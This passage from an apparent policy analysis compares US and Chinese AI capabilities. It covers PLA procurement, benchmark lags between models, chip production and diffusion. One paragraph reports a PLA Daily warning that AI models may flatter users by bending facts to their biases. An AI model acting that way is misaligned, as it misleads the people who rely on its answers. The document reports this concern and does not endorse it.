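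The notices cover nearly every aspect of warfare. In one, the PLA requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it requested software that would read news and social media to predict political tensions and unrest abroad. Many requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines or counter American satellites, which suggests the PLA still regards the sea and space as areas of American strength.

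A procurement notice is better evidence of a perceived need than an article is, because it commits money and a supplier has to deliver. But the notices are poor evidence of military strength, because they do not show whether the winning companies produced anything that worked or whether any unit uses it. The collection contains no secret documents and no orders for major weapons. Other researchers cannot easily check it, since the originals are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld their citations.

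*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), published by the same three analysts in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026, went further and said that "the PLA is delivering" on its ambitions. But its examples are drone swarms still in development and robots that the military has asked manufacturers to build. The documents are much better evidence of the speed and breadth of Chinese experiments than of their results. The article also accepts that the United States keeps important advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience.

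Later reports link the PLA to the civilian models that have narrowed the gap with America. In November 2026, two US House committees cited procurement records in which the military sought servers for a command system that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the records also covered medical notes, software development and cyberattack exercises. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters, but the committees did not disclose what the visitors discussed. The committees want wider restrictions on Chinese models in the United States, which gives them a reason to stress the military connection.

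Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so the PLA can run them on its own isolated networks. It can therefore match the US military more easily in the capability of its models than in its use of them, because turning a downloaded model into a dependable part of a command system requires military data, testing and trained staff.

Some Chinese researchers with military ties still seem to value American technology above China's. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026, for Reuters) reports that they used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. According to Sizov, at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. They may simply have preferred Nvidia's familiar software, but the attempts do not suggest much confidence in Chinese replacements.

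### Why officers and companies may disagree

Model builders such as Lin Junyang and Yao Shunyu regard computing power as the main constraint. The military writers Bresnick studied complained far more about other problems, and only a few discussed the need for Chinese semiconductors, partly because they wrote before the chip controls. The military also needs AI for a different job. A chatbot company can release a model, watch millions of people use it and correct its mistakes the following week, whereas an armed force may wait decades for a war and then have little time to correct anything.

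China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data on which to train AI. Exercises produce some, but several of the writers Bresnick reviewed warned that they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitised it. The military also needs data it cannot get from the public internet, such as the electronic signatures of foreign radars. Chinese engineers have proposed using simulated data and methods that learn from fewer examples, but simulations reflect what their designers already believe about the enemy.

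Testing is difficult for the same reason. No one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and the writers Bresnick studied found that the PLA lacked agreed standards for the tests it could run. They wanted engineers to test each drone alone and then as part of a swarm, because a drone that works alone may fail when it depends on others. Officers also have no public benchmark for a war against the United States, whereas company heads who call a model equal to its American rival are usually referring to shared benchmarks.

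They also have to consider whether commanders will trust AI and whether the Party has confidence in its commanders. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA wants AI to advise on decisions partly because it doubts its own officers' judgement. Zhang and Meng present the same idea more tactfully, proposing a database of past wars and exercises that commanders could consult through a large model, so that skilled command would no longer depend on a few gifted individuals. The database would help inexperienced officers, but it would draw partly on the exercise data that the writers Bresnick cites distrusted.

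Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, give further reason to doubt that data, reporting falsified training certificates, maintenance records and evaluation reports in the PLA. A model trained on such records would overestimate how ready units are. Each unit also has a political commissar alongside its military commander, which could slow decisions in combat. Faster analysis from AI is of limited use to an officer who must wait for political approval before acting on it. The leadership has removed many senior commanders, including members of the Central Military Commission, and may be choosing replacements for loyalty. Jones and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses, to balance the usual attention to Chinese strengths, and they acknowledge that the PLA has improved almost across the board.

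The *PLA Daily* has shown some of the same unease, warning in June 2026 that AI models may bend the facts to suit their users' biases (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). The danger seems especially serious in an organisation where subordinates already have reasons to tell their superiors what they want to hear. For years the newspaper has also promised that AI will not replace commanders. In July 2026 Xi called for more military use of AI and autonomous systems, and Lim (2026) argues in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the promise may no longer hold.

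Political reliability also matters more to the PLA than to most companies. CNAS notes that Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western models carry Western political values and could influence their users. That would be a reason to prefer a Chinese model even if it were slightly worse. CNAS also argues that no Chinese company can refuse the Party's request for help, though practical obstacles slow the military's use of civilian technology.

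For these reasons, an officer could accept that Chinese models have nearly caught up and still rate the PLA well behind. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* points out that armed forces take years to absorb AI. A lead of a few months in models may therefore not change the officer's judgement much.

### Caution and haste

Overestimating American AI could make Chinese officers both more reluctant to fight now and more eager to arm quickly. Officers who think American forces can find and strike Chinese ships much faster than the PLA can respond have a good reason to advise against war, at least until China has improved. The same belief can make them want to field new systems before anyone has tested them properly.

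Much of the Chinese writing urges haste. The experts in CSET's study often cited the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up investment. Most of the writers in *The US Factor* also wanted urgent action. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were among the few who objected, warning in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Hu feared falling behind for good, but he also told readers not to be eager for quick success.

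Some of the alarm may be advocacy. Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that works on military AI, wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up". He may have believed it, but his employer stood to gain if the government agreed. Praising American progress also lets writers criticise their own side safely, without accusing any Chinese general of failure. The overestimates in the journals may therefore be larger than those in the PLA's private assessments.

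Many contracts in the procurement records also allow only three to six months. That looks hasty, but Probasco and colleagues interpret the short deadlines and small budgets as a way to try many ideas cheaply and drop those that fail. A cautious buyer might approach an unfamiliar technology this way. The danger would come later, if commanders began to rely on these systems before solving the problems of data and testing.

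In a crisis, overestimating the other side could be more dangerous. Some Chinese experts feared American AI would leave China less time to respond to an attack, and most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought military AI could make preemptive strikes and arms races more likely. If Chinese officers think American forces could disable their command system within minutes, they may want to disperse missiles early or give junior commanders authority to fire. American observers could mistake these precautions for preparations to attack.

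Fear of the original missile gap led the United States to expand its missile forces hastily in the early 1960s, even as better intelligence showed that it was already ahead. It did not attack the Soviet Union. One case cannot predict China's behaviour, but it shows that fear of a stronger rival need not lead to war. The evidence so far suggests that China is also responding with spending and experimentation.

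### What the articles cannot reveal about war plans

Bresnick does not claim that the writers he read have influence within the PLA. Many don't belong to it, and those who do may know nothing about its latest systems or be unable to write about them. Censors can remove articles, and writers can leave out whatever might cause them trouble. The technical complaints are believable because the writers had little reason to invent weaknesses for an audience of Chinese specialists. But an engineer who knows that a drone's data link fails under jamming may not know whether or when China plans to use the drone in a war.

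Bresnick found his articles by pairing terms such as "weapon" and "deterrence" with "artificial intelligence", and *The US Factor* searched for two words in titles, so neither search targeted war plans. Bresnick reports no argument that China should time a war by the state of its AI, but censors would be unlikely to let a public journal print one. The procurement notices also leave Beijing's intentions unclear. A request for software to track American ships shows that the PLA is preparing for a possible fight with them, but it would do that whether Beijing meant to attack, to deter an attack or only to keep its options open.

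## How large the gap is in models and in chips

Anyone can test a published AI model, so outsiders can check Chinese claims about models more easily than claims about weapons or command systems. Outside estimates of the American lead in models still range from about six weeks to nine months, mostly because they measure different things. Chip production is harder to check because neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes how many AI chips it makes.

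### From test scores to months

Evaluators test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as programming or mathematics problems. One benchmark covers too little to rank a general model, so the better comparisons combine many. Two of the best documented are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the scale that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used to assess DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

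Both borrow from item response theory, a statistical method for marking exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. In CAISI's version, a model with capability θ attempts a task with difficulty δ and succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals the model's capability. A computer calculates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Epoch's version also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with capability.

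CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On this scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

To express such a difference in months, an analyst looks up when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used early test results to estimate its ECI score at about 155.5. That is between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 5.3 and 4.4 months before K3, so the lag is between those two figures.

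People usually mean this backward-looking lag when they talk about the gap. A planner might care more about the forward-looking lag, the time China will need to reach today's American level. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and scaling01 expects Chinese models to match it 11 months later, in March 2027, with a plausible range of about 9 to 14 months. The forward-looking lag is longer partly because Chinese scores on this index have risen more slowly than American ones.

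Neither figure shows how much better the leading model is. Suppose the best American score rises by 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 points a month. A Chinese model that is seven months behind then trails by 8.75 points. If growth doubles to 30 points a year, the same seven-month lag becomes a gap of 17.5 points, twice as large in capability.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best ECI score nearly doubled from April 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of only four months but by 8 points, a gap that would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so Chinese developers seem to have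 got closer in time without getting much closer in capability. The period is short, though, and a few big releases could distort the averages.

### The newest estimates

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed US models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Chan gave Congress a similar but vaguer estimate of "several months or more" in 2026.

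CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 put it about eight months behind, but DeepSeek's own published results put it level with American models that were two months old. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that DeepSeek admitted V4 still trailed the leading closed models on broad world knowledge, though it beat GPT-5.4 on competitive programming.

Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In cyber skills it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

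Kimi K3 followed a month later and divided opinion. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts its launch with the estimates of a six-to-12-month lead that had comforted US officials. Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, had just released a strong model of its own. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* calls K3 "a true frontier model" and notes that it came third on the overall index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The analyst scaling01 calculates a lag of only about a month and a half on that index.

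K3 did less well on other tests. The British AI Security Institute and CAISI had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes also gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

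K3 may also have been less surprising than it looked. Zvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary ECI score falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. K3 is almost twice the size of V4 Pro, and Zvi thinks Moonshot won't be able to repeat such an increase for a while. The fall in the gap from eight months in April to about five in July therefore doesn't necessarily mean that China was suddenly catching up, especially since the two figures come from different scales.

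China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports the most optimistic figure, a gap of around 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the American financial news company. Bloomberg's earlier figures were 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily gives only the top of that range, 15 percent, which makes the fall look steeper.

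*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174 by 11 November. That is more than 18 points above K3's preliminary score, although K3 was by then four months old and newer Chinese models may score higher. Fable 5.2 also scored higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted, so American progress may have sped up again. If it has, the same lag in months now means a larger difference in capability. Later that month, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

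| Measure | Chinese model or period | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average, 2023–2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Tests that DeepSeek chose | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2 months | CAISI |
| CAISI's overall tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| ECI, preliminary | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 |
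| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | After DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | About 3 percent | China Daily |

### Why 3 percent and seven months can both be right

A percentage difference between two scores can be hard to interpret when the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 scored 1,679 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 1,631 on Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that 48-point difference means voters would prefer K3's work about 57 percent of the time. As a percentage of the score, the difference is 2.9 percent, but it would fall to 1.8 percent if Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, even though the models would be the same.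 The same problem affects the 2.7 percent American lead that the Fudan analysis quoted, which also appears in Stanford University's AI Index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

Many benchmarks are also saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right. On the three mathematics tests that CAISI used, GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both scored between 95 and 100 percent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80. Their plain averages across the four tests would be 83 and 93 percent, so Mythos Preview would appear only slightly better overall despite scoring nearly twice as high on PortBench.

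Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot's K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none covered cyber skills or long documents. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it knew V4's results and included some that developers could not have trained on.

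CAISI's results also depend on its choice to give equal weight to five fields, including cyber operations, where American models are especially strong. CAISI is also part of the US government, which is competing with China. A company that wants a cheap model to build websites could reasonably prefer Arena's ranking. But CAISI and Epoch are better for a general comparison of the two countries, because their methods give less weight to tests that nearly every model passes.

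Some Chinese developers also use distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger American model and training their own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to a memo from Fudan University (2026). The CNAS report *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as one way Chinese developers try to make up for a lack of computing power.

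Distillation could make a model look better on common tasks than on unusual ones, because the copied answers contain far more examples of common tasks. American companies also block many requests for help with hacking, so there are fewer answers on hacking to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak cyber results.

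Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, attributes much of China's apparent progress to it. Zvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly helped produce K3 but is nowhere near the full explanation for it. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and stay close to American ones through distillation and loopholes in export controls, but it sells competing models and has an interest in tighter rules. If distillation matters as much as the committees believe, China's position depends partly on continued access to American models, and its lag could grow if American companies cut off that access.

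Finally, nearly all these comparisons use released models, and American laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, but the public got a comparable model only in June. scaling01 thinks this explains much of K3's apparent success, because K3 was compared with the American models on sale in July rather than the best that existed. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but they have less computing power to build a secret lead, so public rankings probably understate the American advantage.

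Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months, which looks optimistic but not unreasonable against these measurements. His figure agrees with the 2.9 months that scaling01 estimates from the trend on the Artificial Analysis index, but it is well below most estimates from Epoch and CAISI. Forecasts of model parity also depend on which index is used. If present trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never catch up on the ECI.

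### When the lag matters less

For some purposes, the gap between the two countries matters less than what a Chinese model can already do. CNAS argues in *Red Lines* that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better.

The House committees concluded in November 2026 that nobody could still assume China was safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their main example was Zhipu's newest open-weight model. In September, an American developer had found that the model could build complete attacks on software about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The example is weak evidence that the lag is shrinking, because five months is hardly less than six. It is much better evidence for the argument in *Red Lines*, because anyone can now download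 a model with this ability.

Epoch's own tests support both parts of that reading. Bogaart and colleagues report that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. But the best open-weight model in October scored about the same on cyber tasks as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The British AI Security Institute found larger gaps outside narrow cyber tasks, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

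Customers may not need the best model. Williams (2026) writes in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, published by CSIS, that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. China can therefore gain users, and some dangerous capabilities, without reaching parity in models.

### How much computing power China can make

China's domestic compute supply depends on how many AI chips it makes in a year, how powerful each one is, and what share of that power remains usable when thousands of chips work together. In a hypothetical case, China makes a million chips, each a sixth as powerful as Nvidia's best, and its clusters are 70 percent as efficient as Nvidia's. Those million chips would supply only as much compute as about 117,000 Nvidia chips (1,000,000 × 1/6 × 0.7).

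Public estimates of the number of chips are old and inconsistent. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the US export control agency, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. Kessler had a reason to present the controls as effective. Each 910C also contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, so a count of dies is twice as high as a count of chips.

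SMIC's manufacturing yield limits how many AI chips Huawei can get. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) cites reports that only 40 percent of Huawei's advanced AI chips came off the production line in working order, up from 20 percent a year earlier. That improvement doubles the number of working chips the same factories can produce.

One cause of the waste is lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. SMIC has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Recorded Future expected this to hold China back on chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation, which includes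 the 910C.

Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without enough of it, a fast processor sits idle much of the time. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of the world's supply, and Washington restricted sales to China in December 2024. The consultancy SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that memory would limit Huawei's output more than processors would. Huawei said the same month that its next chips would use memory of its own design. If SMIC made twice as many processors but the memory supply stayed the same, Huawei could not finish many more AI chips.

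The gap in chip performance is large and may be growing. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates from published specifications and company plans that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He thinks the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, still trails Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. A single ratio cannot capture all the differences between chips. Feith also supports the export controls, but anyone can check his figures against the companies' plans.

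The share of chips' computing power that is usable in large clusters is the hardest number to find. A company that needs five or more Huawei chips to replace one from Nvidia also needs more connections between them, and each connection can slow the work or fail. Most developers have also written their software for Nvidia's chips. These problems should diminish as Chinese companies gain experience, so this share is probably what China can improve fastest without better lithography.

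In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used chip numbers and performance to estimate that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output grows in this forecast, but Nvidia's grows faster. These are not national totals, because both countries have other chip designers. Even if China's true share were double these estimates, its domestic compute supply would still be a small fraction of America's.

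### What China already has

China trails the United States by less in total computing power than in annual chip production, because it has bought and smuggled foreign chips. Since 2022, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart and colleagues. That is a ratio of about seven to one. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, so they can use somewhat more than China's 10 percent share.

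These figures are hard to reconcile with the *Qiushi* article's claim of a Chinese advantage in computing power. If all 420,000 chips in the clusters it counts were Huawei's best, they would equal 52,500 to 84,000 of Nvidia's best by Feith's ratios, fewer than some individual American clusters contain. The real clusters may be larger and include Nvidia chips, but they would have to be much larger to support the claim. Lin Junyang estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and the lower end of that range is closer to the evidence.

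New AI computing capacity worldwide doubles about every nine months, so the sevenfold gap, which is 2.8 doublings, equals about 25 months. By that rough measure, China is two years behind in computing power but only about half a year behind in models. Chinese developers seem to get more from each chip, and they can copy ideas that American companies paid to discover, but they might not be able to do so indefinitely. CNAS calls China's shortage of computing power "large and growing" in *Adversarial Distillation*.

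### Self-sufficiency is not parity

China would be self-sufficient in AI chips if it needed no imports to make and run them, and it would have parity in compute if its total compute matched America's. China could reach either goal without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both require more Chinese chips.

Beijing could stop importing chips at any time and make do with fewer, and it has already moved in that direction. In January 2026 it told customs agents to block Nvidia's H200 and told companies not to buy the chip unless necessary, according to Eye on China. This policy gives Huawei more customers and reduces dependence on America, but it leaves China with less computing power in the short run.

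The United States leads in compute but relies on factories, machines and materials in Asia and Europe. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency in AI technology, from raw materials to applications. But it finds that chip restrictions keep China's total computing power well below America's, and that China can compete on scale only if it succeeds in building the whole chip supply chain at home.

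Making chips in China is only part of self-sufficiency. A chip that SMIC makes with Dutch machines and Korean memory adds to domestic compute supply, but China could lose the ability to make more if those imports stopped. Stewart cites research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain.

The most specific forecast of self-sufficiency is for EUV lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even 2030 may be early for mass production, since ASML needed about 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. But China has the advantage of knowing that the method works, and it has hired former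 ASML engineers.

Parity in compute looks further off than parity in models. Feith and McGuire both expect the compute gap to widen until at least 2027. In 2025, Recorded Future considered money and talent as well as chips, and judged that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States in AI by 2030.

Small differences in assumed growth can greatly change the date when China would catch up in computing power. Suppose China's domestic compute supply starts at 4 percent of America's and American supply grows 2.5-fold each year, the recent worldwide rate. If Chinese supply doubles every year, it falls further behind. If it triples every year, China needs almost 18 years to catch up. If it grows fivefold, China needs fewer than five years. No one can sustain such growth for long, and American growth could slow first for lack of electricity or money. A fivefold increase in a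 single year is conceivable if Huawei solves its memory problem and SMIC's yields jump, but several in a row would probably require EUV machines that work in volume production. An official in Beijing could therefore expect China to need no foreign chips by the early 2030s but still have far less computing power than the United States.

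## How equal AI could become a lasting advantage

China will probably have far less computing power than the United States for years, but some analysts think it could still come out ahead. They argue that a lead of a few months in models brings a country little power, because power comes from using AI throughout its economy and armed forces. If China is better at that, it need only keep its models roughly level with America's, much as Huang Ping seems to recommend, and its other strengths will decide the outcome.

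The argument relies on a theory of diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, holds that technological leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on spreading them. CSET's *National Power After AI* notes that industrialisation took decades to transform the sources of national power. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies this thinking to the present, rejecting the common American picture of a sprint to AGI in favour of a marathon of diffusion. RAND meant this as advice for Washington, so it is not evidence of what Beijing believes.

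CNAS lists five mechanisms through which AI could affect China's power. Electricity, factories and wide adoption would raise economic growth. Cheap Chinese models used abroad would give China influence over information, and military adoption would give it new capabilities. Political upheaval at home or a loss of control over AI could cancel some of these gains. The advantage would last only if the gains led to further gains. Otherwise, the United States could catch up in using AI, as China caught up in building models.

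### Electricity and factories

Data centres run on electricity. China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours in 2023, nearly a third of the world's total and more than twice as much as the United States, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. VandeHei calls electricity the biggest bottleneck for American AI and cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years.

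But China is short of chips, and electricity is no use for AI without them. For now, spare power lets Chinese companies run more of their weaker chips, which use more electricity for the same work. Spare power would become a much bigger advantage if American data centres had to wait for electricity while Chinese chip output rose quickly. If China solves its chip problem late, American companies will have had time to build power plants.

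AI could help factory robots that repeat fixed motions adapt to new parts and tasks. That would make goods cheaper and, in a war, speed up the production of drones and missiles. China had 2,027,200 factory robots operating in 2024, and the United States had 393,700, according to CSIS. China also has far more factory workers, so the difference per worker is smaller, and most of these robots don't yet use advanced AI. Beijing's targets for AI in manufacturing are modest compared with the number of robots. By 2027 it wants three to five general industrial models in use, 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*.

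Competition can also keep Chinese companies from profiting from AI. Local governments often subsidise the same industries, and total profits in China's electric vehicle industry fell by 33 percent from 2017 to 2024, according to CSIS. Low prices help companies win export markets but leave them with less to invest. If AI cuts a manufacturer's costs and competitors force it to lower its prices by the same amount, the benefit goes to its customers, many of whom live abroad.

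### Cheap models abroad

Chinese companies give away open-weight models that are expensive to develop, hoping to gain users, improvements by outside programmers and a say in technical standards. VandeHei reports that five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent models, come from Chinese firms. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. A model that answers political questions as Beijing prefers could also give China some influence over what foreigners read.

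Free, downloadable models suit a country short of chips, because foreigners run them on their own hardware. But they bring in little money, and a developer who chose one for its price can easily switch to a cheaper one. OpenRouter also attracts developers who shop around, so its rankings are weak evidence about companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

China's open models help the United States too. CSIS notes that part of America's apparent success in adopting AI comes from American companies using Chinese models. If these models raise adoption in both countries, they are unlikely by themselves to give China a lasting lead. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, predicts that American firms will lead in the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology abroad and put AI into machines and factories.

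### What the 90 percent goal measures

China's best-known AI target, set by the AI+ programme, is 90 percent integration by 2030. VandeHei describes this as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy, while American Affairs describes it as 90 percent integration in six key areas, up from 70 percent in 2027.

The State Council's Chinese text is narrower than either description, because it applies both percentages to the uptake of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. The same passage lists the six areas, including science, industry and public administration, but the percentages do not measure how far AI has changed them. The text also doesn't specify whether it means 90 percent of people, companies or devices. China could therefore come close to the target by selling phones with AI assistants, without making any factory more productive.

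The methods for reaching the goal are more impressive than the number. American Affairs describes a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) that requires provinces to contribute their own money, which gives local officials a reason to show results. Officials win promotion through visible achievements in the sectors Beijing favours. Many cities issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power. Hangzhou has offered single vouchers worth up to $1.1 million, while the United States has nothing similar.

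Such a system can spread a technology quickly, but it rewards officials for whatever inspectors can count. War on the Rocks mentions reports that many Chinese AI data centres are unused.

Three surveys compared by CSIS disagree about which country uses AI more. In July 2024, the software company SAS found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. In March 2025, McKinsey found almost no difference between Greater China and North America. In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 percent in the United States. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment. That is plausible for factories and ports, but these surveys do not support it for the whole economy.

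Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee that China was far from being a science and technology superpower if judged by its capacity for diffusion. His view is at odds with predictions of Chinese success that use the theory, though it may be out of date because it came before DeepSeek's R1 and the AI+ programme.

### Military absorption

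An armed force that gets the data, testing and training right should find targets faster, plan faster and control more uncrewed weapons. There is no public measure of how far either side has got. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning prototypes into systems that troops trust. Estes also thinks a three-month lead in models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at putting AI to use.

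American forces face two limits on using AI that China's forces may not. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI's contract provides models only through the cloud, so a unit that loses its connection cannot use them. The PLA can avoid both limits by running open-weight models on its own networks.

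But the PLA still has problems with data, testing and trust, and China's factories may help it more than China's software does. VandeHei notes that the Chinese company DJI has over 70 percent of the global drone market. A country that can replace its losses quickly can accept less capable drones, though civilian drones still need modifications, including protection against jamming, before they are dependable weapons. The United States has already used AI in real military campaigns, so there is little evidence yet that China is integrating AI into its military faster.

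### Ageing, weak demand and too few chips

China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and its population over 60 is nearly as large as the entire US population. Ageing gives China some reason to adopt AI, since robots can replace retiring workers. But youth unemployment is about 19 percent, and AI is likely to take over office work sooner than factory or care work. It could therefore leave graduates without jobs while factories and nursing homes still lack staff.

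Chinese consumers also buy too little of what the country already makes. If AI raises output but not wages, China will have to export even more, and other countries may put tariffs on its goods. CFR's *AI's economic winners* says the two leaders in frontier models will not necessarily gain the most from AI. Who gains depends partly on labour markets, government finances and the link between job losses and consumer demand.

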